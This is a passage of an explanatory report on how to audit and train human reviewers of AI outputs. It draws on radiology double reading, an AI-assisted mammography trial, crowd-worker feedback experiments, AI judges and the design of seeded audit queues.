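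People may also try harder when they know someone will check their work. In a field experiment reported in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), crowd workers marked the centres of cells in images. The quality of the work was 7.2% lower among workers who knew their labels would be thrown away. They presumably had the same skill as the others but less reason to use it. If audits work this way, the benefit could disappear soon after the audits stop.

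A lower threshold could also explain the entire gain. For example, if reviewers' sensitivity rose from 50% to 81% and their false-positive rate from 4% to 19%, their net detection rate would rise from 0.46 to 0.62, while d′ would stay at about 1.75. Luo and Gao mention that raters who almost never report a problem sometimes start reporting more.

The largest improvements have the same limitation. When a score fell below an acceptable level, Meta investigated. On one product, reviewers' recall (sensitivity) rose from 0.58 to 0.80 for failed conversations. On another, it rose from 0.24 to 0.81 for cases where the business hadn't supplied the information. Luck may explain some of the recovery, as with Itri's 31 injuries, but it is unlikely to explain a jump as large as the second unless the audit covered very few cases. Reviewers who miss three quarters of a certain kind of problem have probably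 misunderstood a rule, and someone may have explained it to them. A lower threshold for flagging problems may also have contributed, since reviewers with a 5% false-positive rate could raise recall from 0.58 to 0.80 just by accepting a false-positive rate of 16%.

### When the labels stopped disagreeing

After the ten flat weeks, the human reviewers' labels no longer disagreed with the audit on any measure. Luo and Gao call the human reading "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and say that nobody should report a net detection rate for the reviewers after that point.

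They are surely right. If reviewers got 19% of labels wrong, as in the example above, the chance of auditing 100 labels and finding no disagreements would be less than one in a billion. Even excellent reviewers would sometimes disagree with an independent auditor, if only because the auditor makes mistakes too.

Luo and Gao don't explain what happened. The auditors may have started to see the reviewers' labels and confirm them, or a software change may have copied one set of labels into the other. In an experiment with 410 annotators (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025), those who saw an AI model's suggested labels gave labels closer to the model's. An auditor who sees a reviewer's label could be influenced in the same way.

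A manager who tracked only the disagreement rate would have seen a complete success. The risk of being misled is greater when disagreement falls gradually, because nothing looks suspicious. Radiology departments had a similar problem with RADPEER's very high agreement rates.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that the people who measure the accuracy of a platform's content moderation share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring, so their figures won't show a mistake in the rulebook. It proposes using appeals as a partial check, because users decide for themselves whether to contest a removal.

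Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 200 of the removals, and the platform reverses 60. By the platform's own admission, at least 0.6% of the removals were wrong, and the true figure may be much higher because many people never appeal. An audit that reported no errors would therefore be mistaken. This check on audits is limited because the person who hears the appeal follows the same rulebook as the original moderator. Appeals against removals also don't cover harmful posts that moderators left up.

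### Learning to recognise AI writing

The clearest experimental evidence that feedback improves judgement comes from a task with known answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They randomly assigned participants to learn the answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end.

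People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Guessing would give 50%. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group showed no improvement.

A change in threshold can't explain this result, because every pair contained exactly one AI text and people had to choose one. For this kind of test, d′ is √2 × z(share correct), which gives about 0.55 with feedback and 0.2 without. Both scores are low, but the score with feedback includes the early trials, before people had learned much.

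Feedback seems to have helped partly by correcting false beliefs. Many people assumed that the more readable text was written by a human, and those without feedback relied on this assumption more. Some of them were wrong most of the time, presumably because they stuck to a bad rule. Feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, but people without feedback did worse than chance when they were most confident. The feedback group's most confident answers were much more accurate.

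Reviewers of AI outputs might benefit in the same way if they hold a mistaken belief, such as that detailed answers are usually correct. But half of the texts in this experiment were AI-written, whereas harmful outputs are usually rare. All the AI texts came from one model with one set of instructions, so people may have learned that model's style. Milička and colleagues also tested everyone within a single session, so their results don't show whether the improvement lasted.

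### Discussing a case and doing better on the next one

Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, ran randomized experiments that distinguish correcting an answer from improving the worker. Crowd workers answered a question alone, then saw a partner's answer, talked for two minutes and gave a final answer. Some pairs did this at the start of the session and then worked alone. Others worked alone first, so the researchers could compare solo work with and without an earlier discussion.

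Discussion clearly improved people's answers to the questions they discussed, whether they were telling huskies from malamutes, reading licence plates or transcribing speech. On the dog pictures, majority votes were wrong about half as often when the workers had discussed the pictures. But once people went back to working alone, earlier discussion made no detectable difference to their answers.

To find out why, Ho and Yin ran further experiments in which workers judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. They varied whether an expert explained the right answer after the discussion and whether the later questions used the same idea.

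| Questions | Expert feedback after discussion | Later questions on the same idea | Better work alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, licence plates, speech | No | No | No, in any of the three |
| Meals, 386 workers | No | Yes | No |
| Meals, 432 workers | Yes | No | No |
| Meals, 334 workers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People improved only when they received expert feedback and the next questions used the same idea. The conversations suggest one reason discussion wasn't enough. Two workers might agree that peanut butter contains more protein than banana but still not know how to choose between peanut butter and cream cheese. Similarly, the residents in Itri's missed-case conferences improved most on the injuries they had discussed.

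In a follow-up, all 494 workers got expert feedback. Those who had also discussed the questions made errors on 27.3% of later questions, compared with 22.7% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ho and Yin conclude that the feedback probably caused the earlier improvement and that discussion added little.

This is plausible, but none of the experiments directly compared feedback alone with no feedback. The one positive result (p = 0.019) is one of six tests of later solo work. If nothing had any effect, there would be about a one in nine chance of at least one result that strong. The training consisted of only two questions before the solo work, so months of discrepancy meetings might do more.

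### Better workers, or fewer bad ones?

Crowd-work companies often insert questions with known answers into tasks, usually to identify careless workers. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues used such questions to give workers feedback. Workers had to draw a box around every face in a photograph. After some photographs, the software showed them the correct boxes, the faces they had missed and their accuracy.

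The average overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones rose from 73.7% without feedback to 75.5% with it. It reached 79.3% in a redesigned version that gave extra tests to people who did badly, paid bonuses for good work and blocked people who kept failing. A separate comparison showed no significant difference between using warnings and using bonuses as the consequence.

Part of these gains may come from workers leaving. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that many people in the feedback groups stopped after a few photographs, which they welcome as a sign that quality checks deter some workers. If people who scored 55% originally did a tenth of the work, losing them would raise the average from 73.7% to 75.8%, even if nobody improved. An employer may be happy with that, but it wouldn't show that people learn from feedback.

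The quality of the work held steady when known-answer photographs appeared throughout the job, but when they all came at the start, it fell as people went on, just as it did without feedback. Regular feedback may therefore work partly by reminding people to concentrate, though people leaving the job could affect this comparison too.

People can also learn what is typical of a collection without getting better at judging individual items. In *Human biases in body measurement estimation* (2020), crowd workers guessed people's height and weight from photographs and became slightly more accurate with feedback. Workers in Asia started with a lower idea of normal height and weight and moved it towards the average in the photographs. This improved their guesses for that collection but could make them worse for a different group of people. Reviewers of AI outputs could similarly adjust their expectations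 after a batch with an unusual number of harmful outputs.

Studies don't always find a benefit from more guidance either. *LabelAId* (2024) tested software that prompts crowd workers when they seem likely to make a mistake. Workers' accuracy was unrelated to how often they looked at the screens of common mistakes and correct examples. This is weak evidence against such screens, because only about 17 people had the prompts and struggling workers may have looked at the examples more often.

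### Judges of debates

Researchers who study AI oversight have also asked people to judge debates. Two debaters, human or AI, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who doesn't know the subject decides who is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about short stories that only the debaters had read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, compared with 74% when they heard from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

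These judges saw the official answer after every debate and attended regular meetings about the debates that had gone wrong. But they all got this feedback, because the researchers wanted them to be as effective as possible. The experiment therefore compares ways of arguing and can't show whether the feedback improved their judgments.

Even with this feedback, judges of human debates were right only 88% of the time when they said they were at least 95% sure. The answer key may explain some of the gap. Debaters who had read the stories considered the official answer fully arguable in 10% of cases and leaned against it in another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have matched the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Judges may therefore have been marked wrong for some reasonable decisions.

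The meetings also produced practical tips, such as asking an AI debater to summarise the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might reveal the right one. That may have been good advice for GPT-4 in 2023, but it could badly mislead a judge who relied on it with a newer model.

Other debate studies tell us less about whether judges learn. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 judges chosen partly for their agreement with other annotators, so their accuracy partly reflects selection. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured judges' confidence before and after they heard arguments, using the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always answering "50% likely" scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while a single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. These scores cover only the claims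 under discussion, so they don't show whether people judged later claims better on their own.

Checking answers more thoroughly does not replace feedback on whether one's verdicts were right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to research an AI model's answers online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who does this every day without feedback could become steadily more confident in a bad method.

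### Moderators and safety annotators

There seem to be no randomized studies of accuracy feedback to professional moderators, although controlled studies with moderators are possible. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) had 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts in three settings, in random order. But it tested whether explanations helped them work faster, and found that structured explanations did.

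The closest study of people who produce training data is *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025). The annotators created conversations in which an AI system answers questions from a set of documents. Internal staff could message the researchers and met them every week, while external workers had only indirect contact. The two groups differed in more than their feedback, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The meetings did help the researchers find faults in their own instructions. Fixing those faults would improve everyone's work, including that of people who had received no feedback.

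Some safety projects already do most of what an experiment would need. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a collection of labelled conversations for training AI safety filters, project leads rechecked at least 15% of items. They sent every annotator corrections with brief explanations, and set aside at least one full working day between batches for annotators to correct their own work. If the leads had delayed the corrections for a randomly chosen half of the annotators, they could have compared how many mistakes each half made in the next few batches.

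## Can a machine be the second reader?

In breast screening, a machine can do much of the second reader's work. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. AI can also help people judge AI outputs, but the gains are smaller and depend on what the AI shows them. In both fields, it is still unclear whether people who work with AI every day get better or worse at judging on their own.

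### How the Swedish trial used AI

The trial compared two ways of reading mammograms from about 106,000 women in Sweden's national programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, each went to two radiologists, and nearly all the rest went to one.

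Transpara also marked suspicious areas on any mammogram that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to look for themselves before switching on the marks (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, the rule was to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

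The table combines their counts with follow-up results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
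| Interval cancers within two years | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its main aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%, but it didn't establish that AI lowered the rate.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra cancers found were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms in that time. Finding them may have spared some women harsher treatment later, but some of these cancers may have been overdiagnosed. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and the number of low-grade in situ cancers did not rise.

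AI may tend to miss invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The AI group had 31 of these cancers and the control group had 40, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Better verdicts from the same radiologists

The verdicts in the AI group separated cancers from healthy breasts better, with a d′ of about 3.0 compared with 2.8. These figures measure the combined performance of radiologists, software and consensus meetings. The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The trial therefore shows that they got better results when they worked with AI, but not that they became better readers.

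The results may have been better partly because radiologists could use the scores to judge how suspicious to be. Hernström and colleagues tried to use the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more cancers when cancers are rare. The higher the score, the readier the reader should be to recall the woman. This can improve the verdicts even if the reader's ability to spot tumours doesn't change. The marks also help, by drawing attention to something the reader may have overlooked. The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

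The radiologists used their own judgment. They recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Recalling all 655 would have caused several hundred more false alarms.

### Replacing a reader or assisting one

Other trials have used AI in different ways. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI read the mammograms independently alongside two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results when they read. Cases with an AI risk score above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This let the researchers estimate how different combinations of readers would have performed.

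AI-STREAM, a Korean study, compared mammogram reading by a single radiologist with and without help from AI. The figures for both studies come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish randomized trial | Sorted cases and assisted radiologists | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two radiologists | 4% more |
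| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced both radiologists as first readers | 2% fewer |
| AI-STREAM | Assisted a single radiologist | 14% more |

Both ScreenTrustCAD results are compatible with no difference, but they matter because a service that can replace one of its two readers without detecting fewer cancers halves its reading time. Radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided whom to recall.

The review also gives an average for the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. Hernström and colleagues suggest that their own trial found a larger gain because radiologists could see the AI's results while reading, or because the software was different. If the first explanation is right, a service has to choose between showing radiologists the AI's results, which can help them find more cancers, and withholding them, which keeps the radiologists'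 verdicts independent of the AI.

### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists saw a grade that supposedly came from AI, then graded how suspicious the mammogram looked. When the suggested grade was wrong, it led them to grade the mammogram incorrectly.

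According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch's group did not compare these readings with readings done without AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether wrong suggestions do more harm than right ones do good, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use AI.

The group planned to use eye tracking next, according to RSNA (2023), the radiological society whose journal published the experiment. A later eye-tracking study suggests that AI can affect where radiologists look as well as what they decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Hiding the marks until the end of a reading, as in the Swedish trial, may encourage a proper search. But the Swedish radiologists could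 see the risk score from the start, and a low score on a mammogram with cancer is much like a false all-clear.

These findings are compatible with the good results from Sweden. Suppose a reader working alone catches 75% of cancers. With an AI that marks 85% of cancers, the reader catches 90% of the marked ones but only 40% of the others. Overall sensitivity is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 82.5%. The reader misses most of the cancers the AI doesn't mark, but catches more in total than when working alone because the AI marks most cancers. If the AI marked only 60% of cancers, the same reader would catch 70%, fewer than when working alone.

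### Checking facts with an AI rater

Google DeepMind has tested a similar arrangement for AI outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. A majority of three trained fact-checkers set the reference verdict for each of the 1,918 sentences. An AI rater also searched the web, quoted what it found and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed.

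The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, while individual human ratings were right 75.1% of the time on average. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

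This arrangement catches only the mistakes the AI makes when its confidence is below the cut-off. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and these figures imply that around 125 were on sentences above the cut-off, which no person would check. Even if people judged all 280 sentences below the cut-off perfectly, overall accuracy could not exceed about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of crowd workers. Workers with no help were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. They did better than unaided workers when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

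Showing people evidence and letting them draw their own conclusion is sensible, but the result supporting it is weaker than it looks. It was the only one of the nine comparisons to show a significant improvement (p = 0.023). If none of the nine kinds of help had worked, there would still have been nearly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong.

### When practice made the help unnecessary

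In a later round with the same pool of crowd workers, people without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners may therefore hold back people with more practice.

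The raters may have learned to check facts, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to get more practice, and weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

The scoring also allows other explanations. An answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong, so people could raise their scores by choosing it less often. The results give overall accuracy instead of sensitivity and specificity, so they don't show whether people had become better at telling true sentences from false ones or had moved their threshold to suit the proportion of each.

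### Who corrects the machine?

Two studies found little benefit in paying people for accuracy to prevent over-reliance. In one of the DeepMind experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Without help, their accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance, and with help it didn't rise.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The figures supposedly came from AI, but the researchers had written them and put in the errors. Half of the workers could win a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

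The kinds of error that people missed may explain why. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for which emissions to count. A bonus can persuade workers to check a number twice, but checking again won't teach them what those rules mean.

Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so requiring a correction mainly raised their threshold for objecting. Requiring reviewers to write a long explanation for every rejection could have the same effect.

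In a survey a week earlier, some people had reported liking AI less than others did. These people corrected more of the AI's figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptical people detect errors more reliably. That advantage may depend on how often the AI is wrong, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every figure. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptics might do worse than people who trusted it.

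### Rating first, then seeing the AI's verdict

The *EduPanel* experiment, in which experts caught 44% of planted errors, also tested what happens when people commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's. Twelve experts watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed and could revise their own scores. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention that the researchers had planted errors, 26 of which were usable.

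Experts noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those that changed a score by two points on the five-point scale and 55% of those that changed it by four. But they seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

This reluctance can be useful, because an expert who has given a sound score doesn't need to revise it when the AI gives a bad one. But it can also make people ignore good advice. In one video on cell division, the narrator put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, but the AI correctly flagged the error.

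For scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. Error was measured against one researcher's judgement, which had taken the AI's comments into account. When the researchers used the experts' original scores as the reference instead, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

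The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores, which the researchers treat as further evidence that the AI helped. This evidence is less convincing, because twelve people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree more even if the suggestion is wrong.

### The mistakes that nobody checks

Companies increasingly use one AI model to review another's work and ask people to check the reviews. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collects such checks. AI agents handled simulated customer service requests and data analysis tasks, and AI judges examined each step for errors. Three experienced data scientists then decided whether each flagged step contained an error and whether the judge had explained it correctly. They didn't check steps that no judge had flagged.

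This creates verification bias, which distorts measured accuracy when the first verdict decides which cases get a reference verdict. A screening service would have the same problem if it never looked for interval cancers.

Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they favoured precision (the share of flags that are right) over recall (sensitivity). The table adds up their counts across all the tasks and shows why precision alone can mislead.

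| AI judge | Steps flagged | Flags on real errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 248 | 216 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 362 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 266 | 59% |

A manager who chose a judge by precision alone would pick Qwen3, even though it flagged 146 fewer real errors than GPT-OSS-120B did at high effort. All three judges examined the same work, so Qwen3 must have missed at least 146 errors. The sensitivity of each judge remains unknown, because all three may have missed hundreds of other errors.

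The annotators could also see the judge's explanation when they decided whether it was right, so automation bias may have made them too generous. Unlike the judge, they could see the agent's later steps, which would help them recognise a real error but might make an understandable decision look like a mistake, just as a later scan does in RADPEER.

Checking a random sample of unflagged steps would reveal some of the missed errors. It would take a lot of time, since the annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes per task even when the judges had flagged where to look. Meta's combined human and AI review has a similar gap if nobody audits the cases where the two agree.

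### Errors that the judge and the judged model share

A second reader is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reader's. A machine may have this advantage in mammography, because software and people learn to recognise cancer differently. But an AI judge may have learned from much the same text as the model whose work it reviews, and the two may even be versions of the same model. If both have picked up the same false belief, the judge will approve the model's error.

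DeepMind's fact-checker was a version of Gemini that judged sentences written by Gemini. Searching the web gave it some outside evidence, which should have helped, but Jain and colleagues did not measure how many of its mistakes came from false information both models had learned.

Using a model from another company may remove some shared errors, though not all. *EduPanel* tested its system with both a Gemini model and a GPT model. Only the Gemini version overrated visual qualities overall, but both versions overrated the videos' factual accuracy, by 0.83 and 0.66 points respectively. Their agreement would have given false reassurance about factual accuracy, which is arguably the quality that matters most.

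*Counsel* compared how often judges flagged work by models from their own family and from another. It found no significant sign that judges went easier on their own family. This is mildly encouraging, but the test can't rule out shared errors. If all the models had the same misconception about a customer service policy, none of the judges would flag the mistake, and the human annotators would not be asked to review it.

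### Does constant help wear skill away?

There are good reasons to worry that radiologists would get less practice if a machine were the second reader. In the Swedish trial, radiologists needed 44% fewer readings for the AI group. If a service cut every radiologist's readings by the same share, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800. Radiologists would also have fewer chances to learn from a colleague who disagreed with them. But a larger share of the women they recalled would have cancer, so those who followed up their own recalls would see more confirmed tumours.

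The trial allows a rough check for a change in skill, because the same radiologists kept reading without AI for the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives cancer detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Among the remaining 26,000 or so, the rates were about 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without, calculated by subtracting the earlier cancers from the final totals.

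Hernström and colleagues suggest that the growing advantage of AI may reflect a learning curve, as radiologists got used to the software and saw from follow-up tests that its warnings were often right. If they had become better at reading mammograms in general, detection should have risen in the control group too, but it fell. This drop could be an early sign of lost skill, though it amounts to only about eight fewer cancers than expected, which is well within the range of chance. The radiologists may have learned to use the AI better without their own reading changing.

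The DeepMind raters provide weak evidence against a rapid loss of skill. Many of them had worked with AI help between the first and last rounds, yet the pool's unaided accuracy was higher at the end. But the raters had spent only a few hours on the task, while a radiologist might use the same software for twenty years. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests a different risk. People did better work with AI but were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. A reviewer in that state could make more mistakes without having lost any skill.

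## How should an audit of human verdicts on AI outputs be designed?

An audit should use different cases for different purposes. A random sample can show how often a whole team is wrong, and cases with known answers, mixed into ordinary work, can reveal a reviewer who misses far too much. The best cases for teaching are those in which somebody already suspects an error. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from fields where the correct answers are better established, such as mammography and airport security, and nobody seems to have tested the whole design on people who judge AI outputs.

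| Design choice | Main support | How strong for AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count errors from a random sample | Sampling arithmetic | Strong |
| Teach from a separate, targeted sample | Itri's comparison of random and submitted cases | Moderate: one radiology department |
| Hide the first verdict from the second reviewer | Dutch and English breast screening | Moderate |
| Send disagreements to a third person | English screening, Hessel's X-ray experiment | Moderate |
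| Make that person judge before seeing the other verdicts | Hessel's experiment | Weak, mostly inference |
| Measure individuals with seeded cases | Airport X-ray screening | Moderate |
| Explain mistakes soon, then give similar cases | Short experiments with crowd workers and volunteers | Weak |
| Keep teaching cases out of personnel decisions | Radiologists' surveys and experience | Weak |

### Twenty reviewers, two years

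Suppose each reviewer judges 500 outputs a week, 2% of the outputs are unsafe, and auditors re-review a random 5%. Each reviewer sees ten unsafe outputs a week, and the auditors recheck one of them every two weeks on average. It takes about two years to collect 50 audited unsafe cases for one reviewer. Even then, a reviewer who caught 40 of the 50 could have a true sensitivity anywhere between about 67% and 89%. By then, the AI systems and the rules will have changed.

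The same audit works much better for the team. Across all 20 reviewers, it covers ten unsafe outputs a week, or 520 a year, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 3.5 points. It also measures each reviewer's false alarms fairly well, because auditors recheck more than 300 of that person's verdicts on harmless outputs every quarter.

This audit design is poor for teaching reviewers. If they catch 80% of unsafe outputs, the team misses 40 a week and the auditors find two of them, so each reviewer would hear about one of their own misses roughly every ten weeks.

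### Random cases for counting, suspicious cases for teaching

Auditors can find more misses by checking outputs where misses are likely, such as those that drew a complaint or that an AI judge flagged after a person had passed them. Suppose a screening model ranks the week's passed outputs by how suspicious they look, and the top 500 contain 24 of the 40 misses. If the auditors use 250 of their 500 weekly re-reviews on outputs from that list and choose the rest at random, they will find about 12 misses from the list and one from the random sample. These numbers are invented, but Itri's radiology department saw a similar contrast when random reviews found nothing serious in a year and colleagues' submissions revealed many serious errors.

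Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018) report in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* that serious errors at all four of their unrelated radiology practices usually came to light through referring doctors, pathology reports or complaints. They disagree among themselves about whether random audits are worth the resources they take. Some think random audits are better at finding problems such as inappropriate advice on follow-up.

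For AI outputs, the random sample is harder to give up. It can turn up a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to look for, and it provides the team's error rates, which a company needs to correct its estimate of how many outputs are unsafe. A sample half the size would still measure the team's sensitivity to within about five percentage points over a year. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers passed, since checking only the flagged ones would introduce verification bias. Auditors should also keep the targeted cases out of the error rate, or a team that gets better at finding its mistakes will appear to be making more of them.

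### Second and third verdicts

The best evidence for hiding the first verdict from the second reader comes from breast screening. When Dutch researchers added arbitration to their comparison of blinded and non-blinded reading, blinded reading detected 6.8 cancers per 1,000 screens and non-blinded reading 6.3, with almost the same recall rate (2.2% and 2.3%). Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody tested this difference statistically. European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Still, blinding takes little effort when software assigns the work, so even a modest benefit justifies it.

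Some AI researchers already take care to hide earlier verdicts from the second reviewer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tests AI models as monitors of AI agents, has two people independently check the reference answers. The second person's materials leave out the first person's labels and notes, the final answers and the summary statistics. Hiding the statistics is sensible because a reviewer who knows that colleagues flagged 10% of cases may aim for 10%.

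When the two verdicts differ, a third person should decide. At Meta, Luo and Gao compared human reviewers alone, an AI judge alone and a combined process in which a stronger reviewer settles disagreements. The combined process correctly judged whether one agent had completed its task 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the AI judge and 67.9% for the human reviewers. For a second agent, the combined process was right 81.7% of the time, and the AI judge and the human reviewers were each right 75.0% of the time. Luo and Gao reported no confidence intervals for these differences.

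Meta's stronger reviewers see both labels and the AI judge's reasoning before they decide, which may sway them. An arbitrator could instead record a verdict before seeing the others. Similarly, *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects people's judgements of how AI agents handle private information, has annotators submit labels and an explanation before they see an AI-written comparison of the two responses, after which they may revise. No experiment has shown that arbitrators decide better this way, but it resembles the method that worked best in Hessel's X-ray experiment.

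The arbitrator must also be able to decide that nobody was wrong. Posada, Kalsi and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation, criticise treating human disagreement as technical noise. If two reviewers read an ambiguous rule differently, the rule needs rewriting, and neither reviewer's record should show an error. Auditors should also send the arbitrator some cases on which the first two verdicts agree, because two people can make the same mistake.

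### Seeding the queue

Seeding unsafe outputs among the cases under review avoids the two-year wait to collect enough of them. If each reviewer received five a week, they would each have seen 50 in ten weeks. However, seeding also makes unsafe outputs more common in the review than they are in practice.

| Seeded unsafe outputs per reviewer each week | Time to reach 50 | Share of the reviewer's cases that are unsafe |
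|---|---|---|
| None, random audit only | about 2 years | 2.0% |
| 2 | 25 weeks | 2.4% |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 3.0% |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 3.9% |
| 25 | 2 weeks | 6.7% |

Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of unsafe outputs when they see them more often. Their score on seeded outputs may therefore overstate how well they would do without seeding. While it continues, seeding should also help them catch real unsafe outputs, but it may cause more false alarms.

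Airports seed partly for this reason. Their software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers over four years at a European airport. The software altered 2.9% of bag images, close to the share of unsafe cases in the five-a-week row above.

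The airport also tested officers independently by sending people through security with real prohibited items. Officers whose seeded scores were one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding the item in these covert tests. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the seeded ones. Seeded scores can therefore help compare reviewers, but a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded problems may catch a noticeably smaller share of real ones.

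### What gives a seed away

Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which officers thought that about a third of the seeded images at one airport looked artificial. A reviewer who recognises a seed will treat it differently, so a large part of the work of seeding an audit is making convincing fakes.

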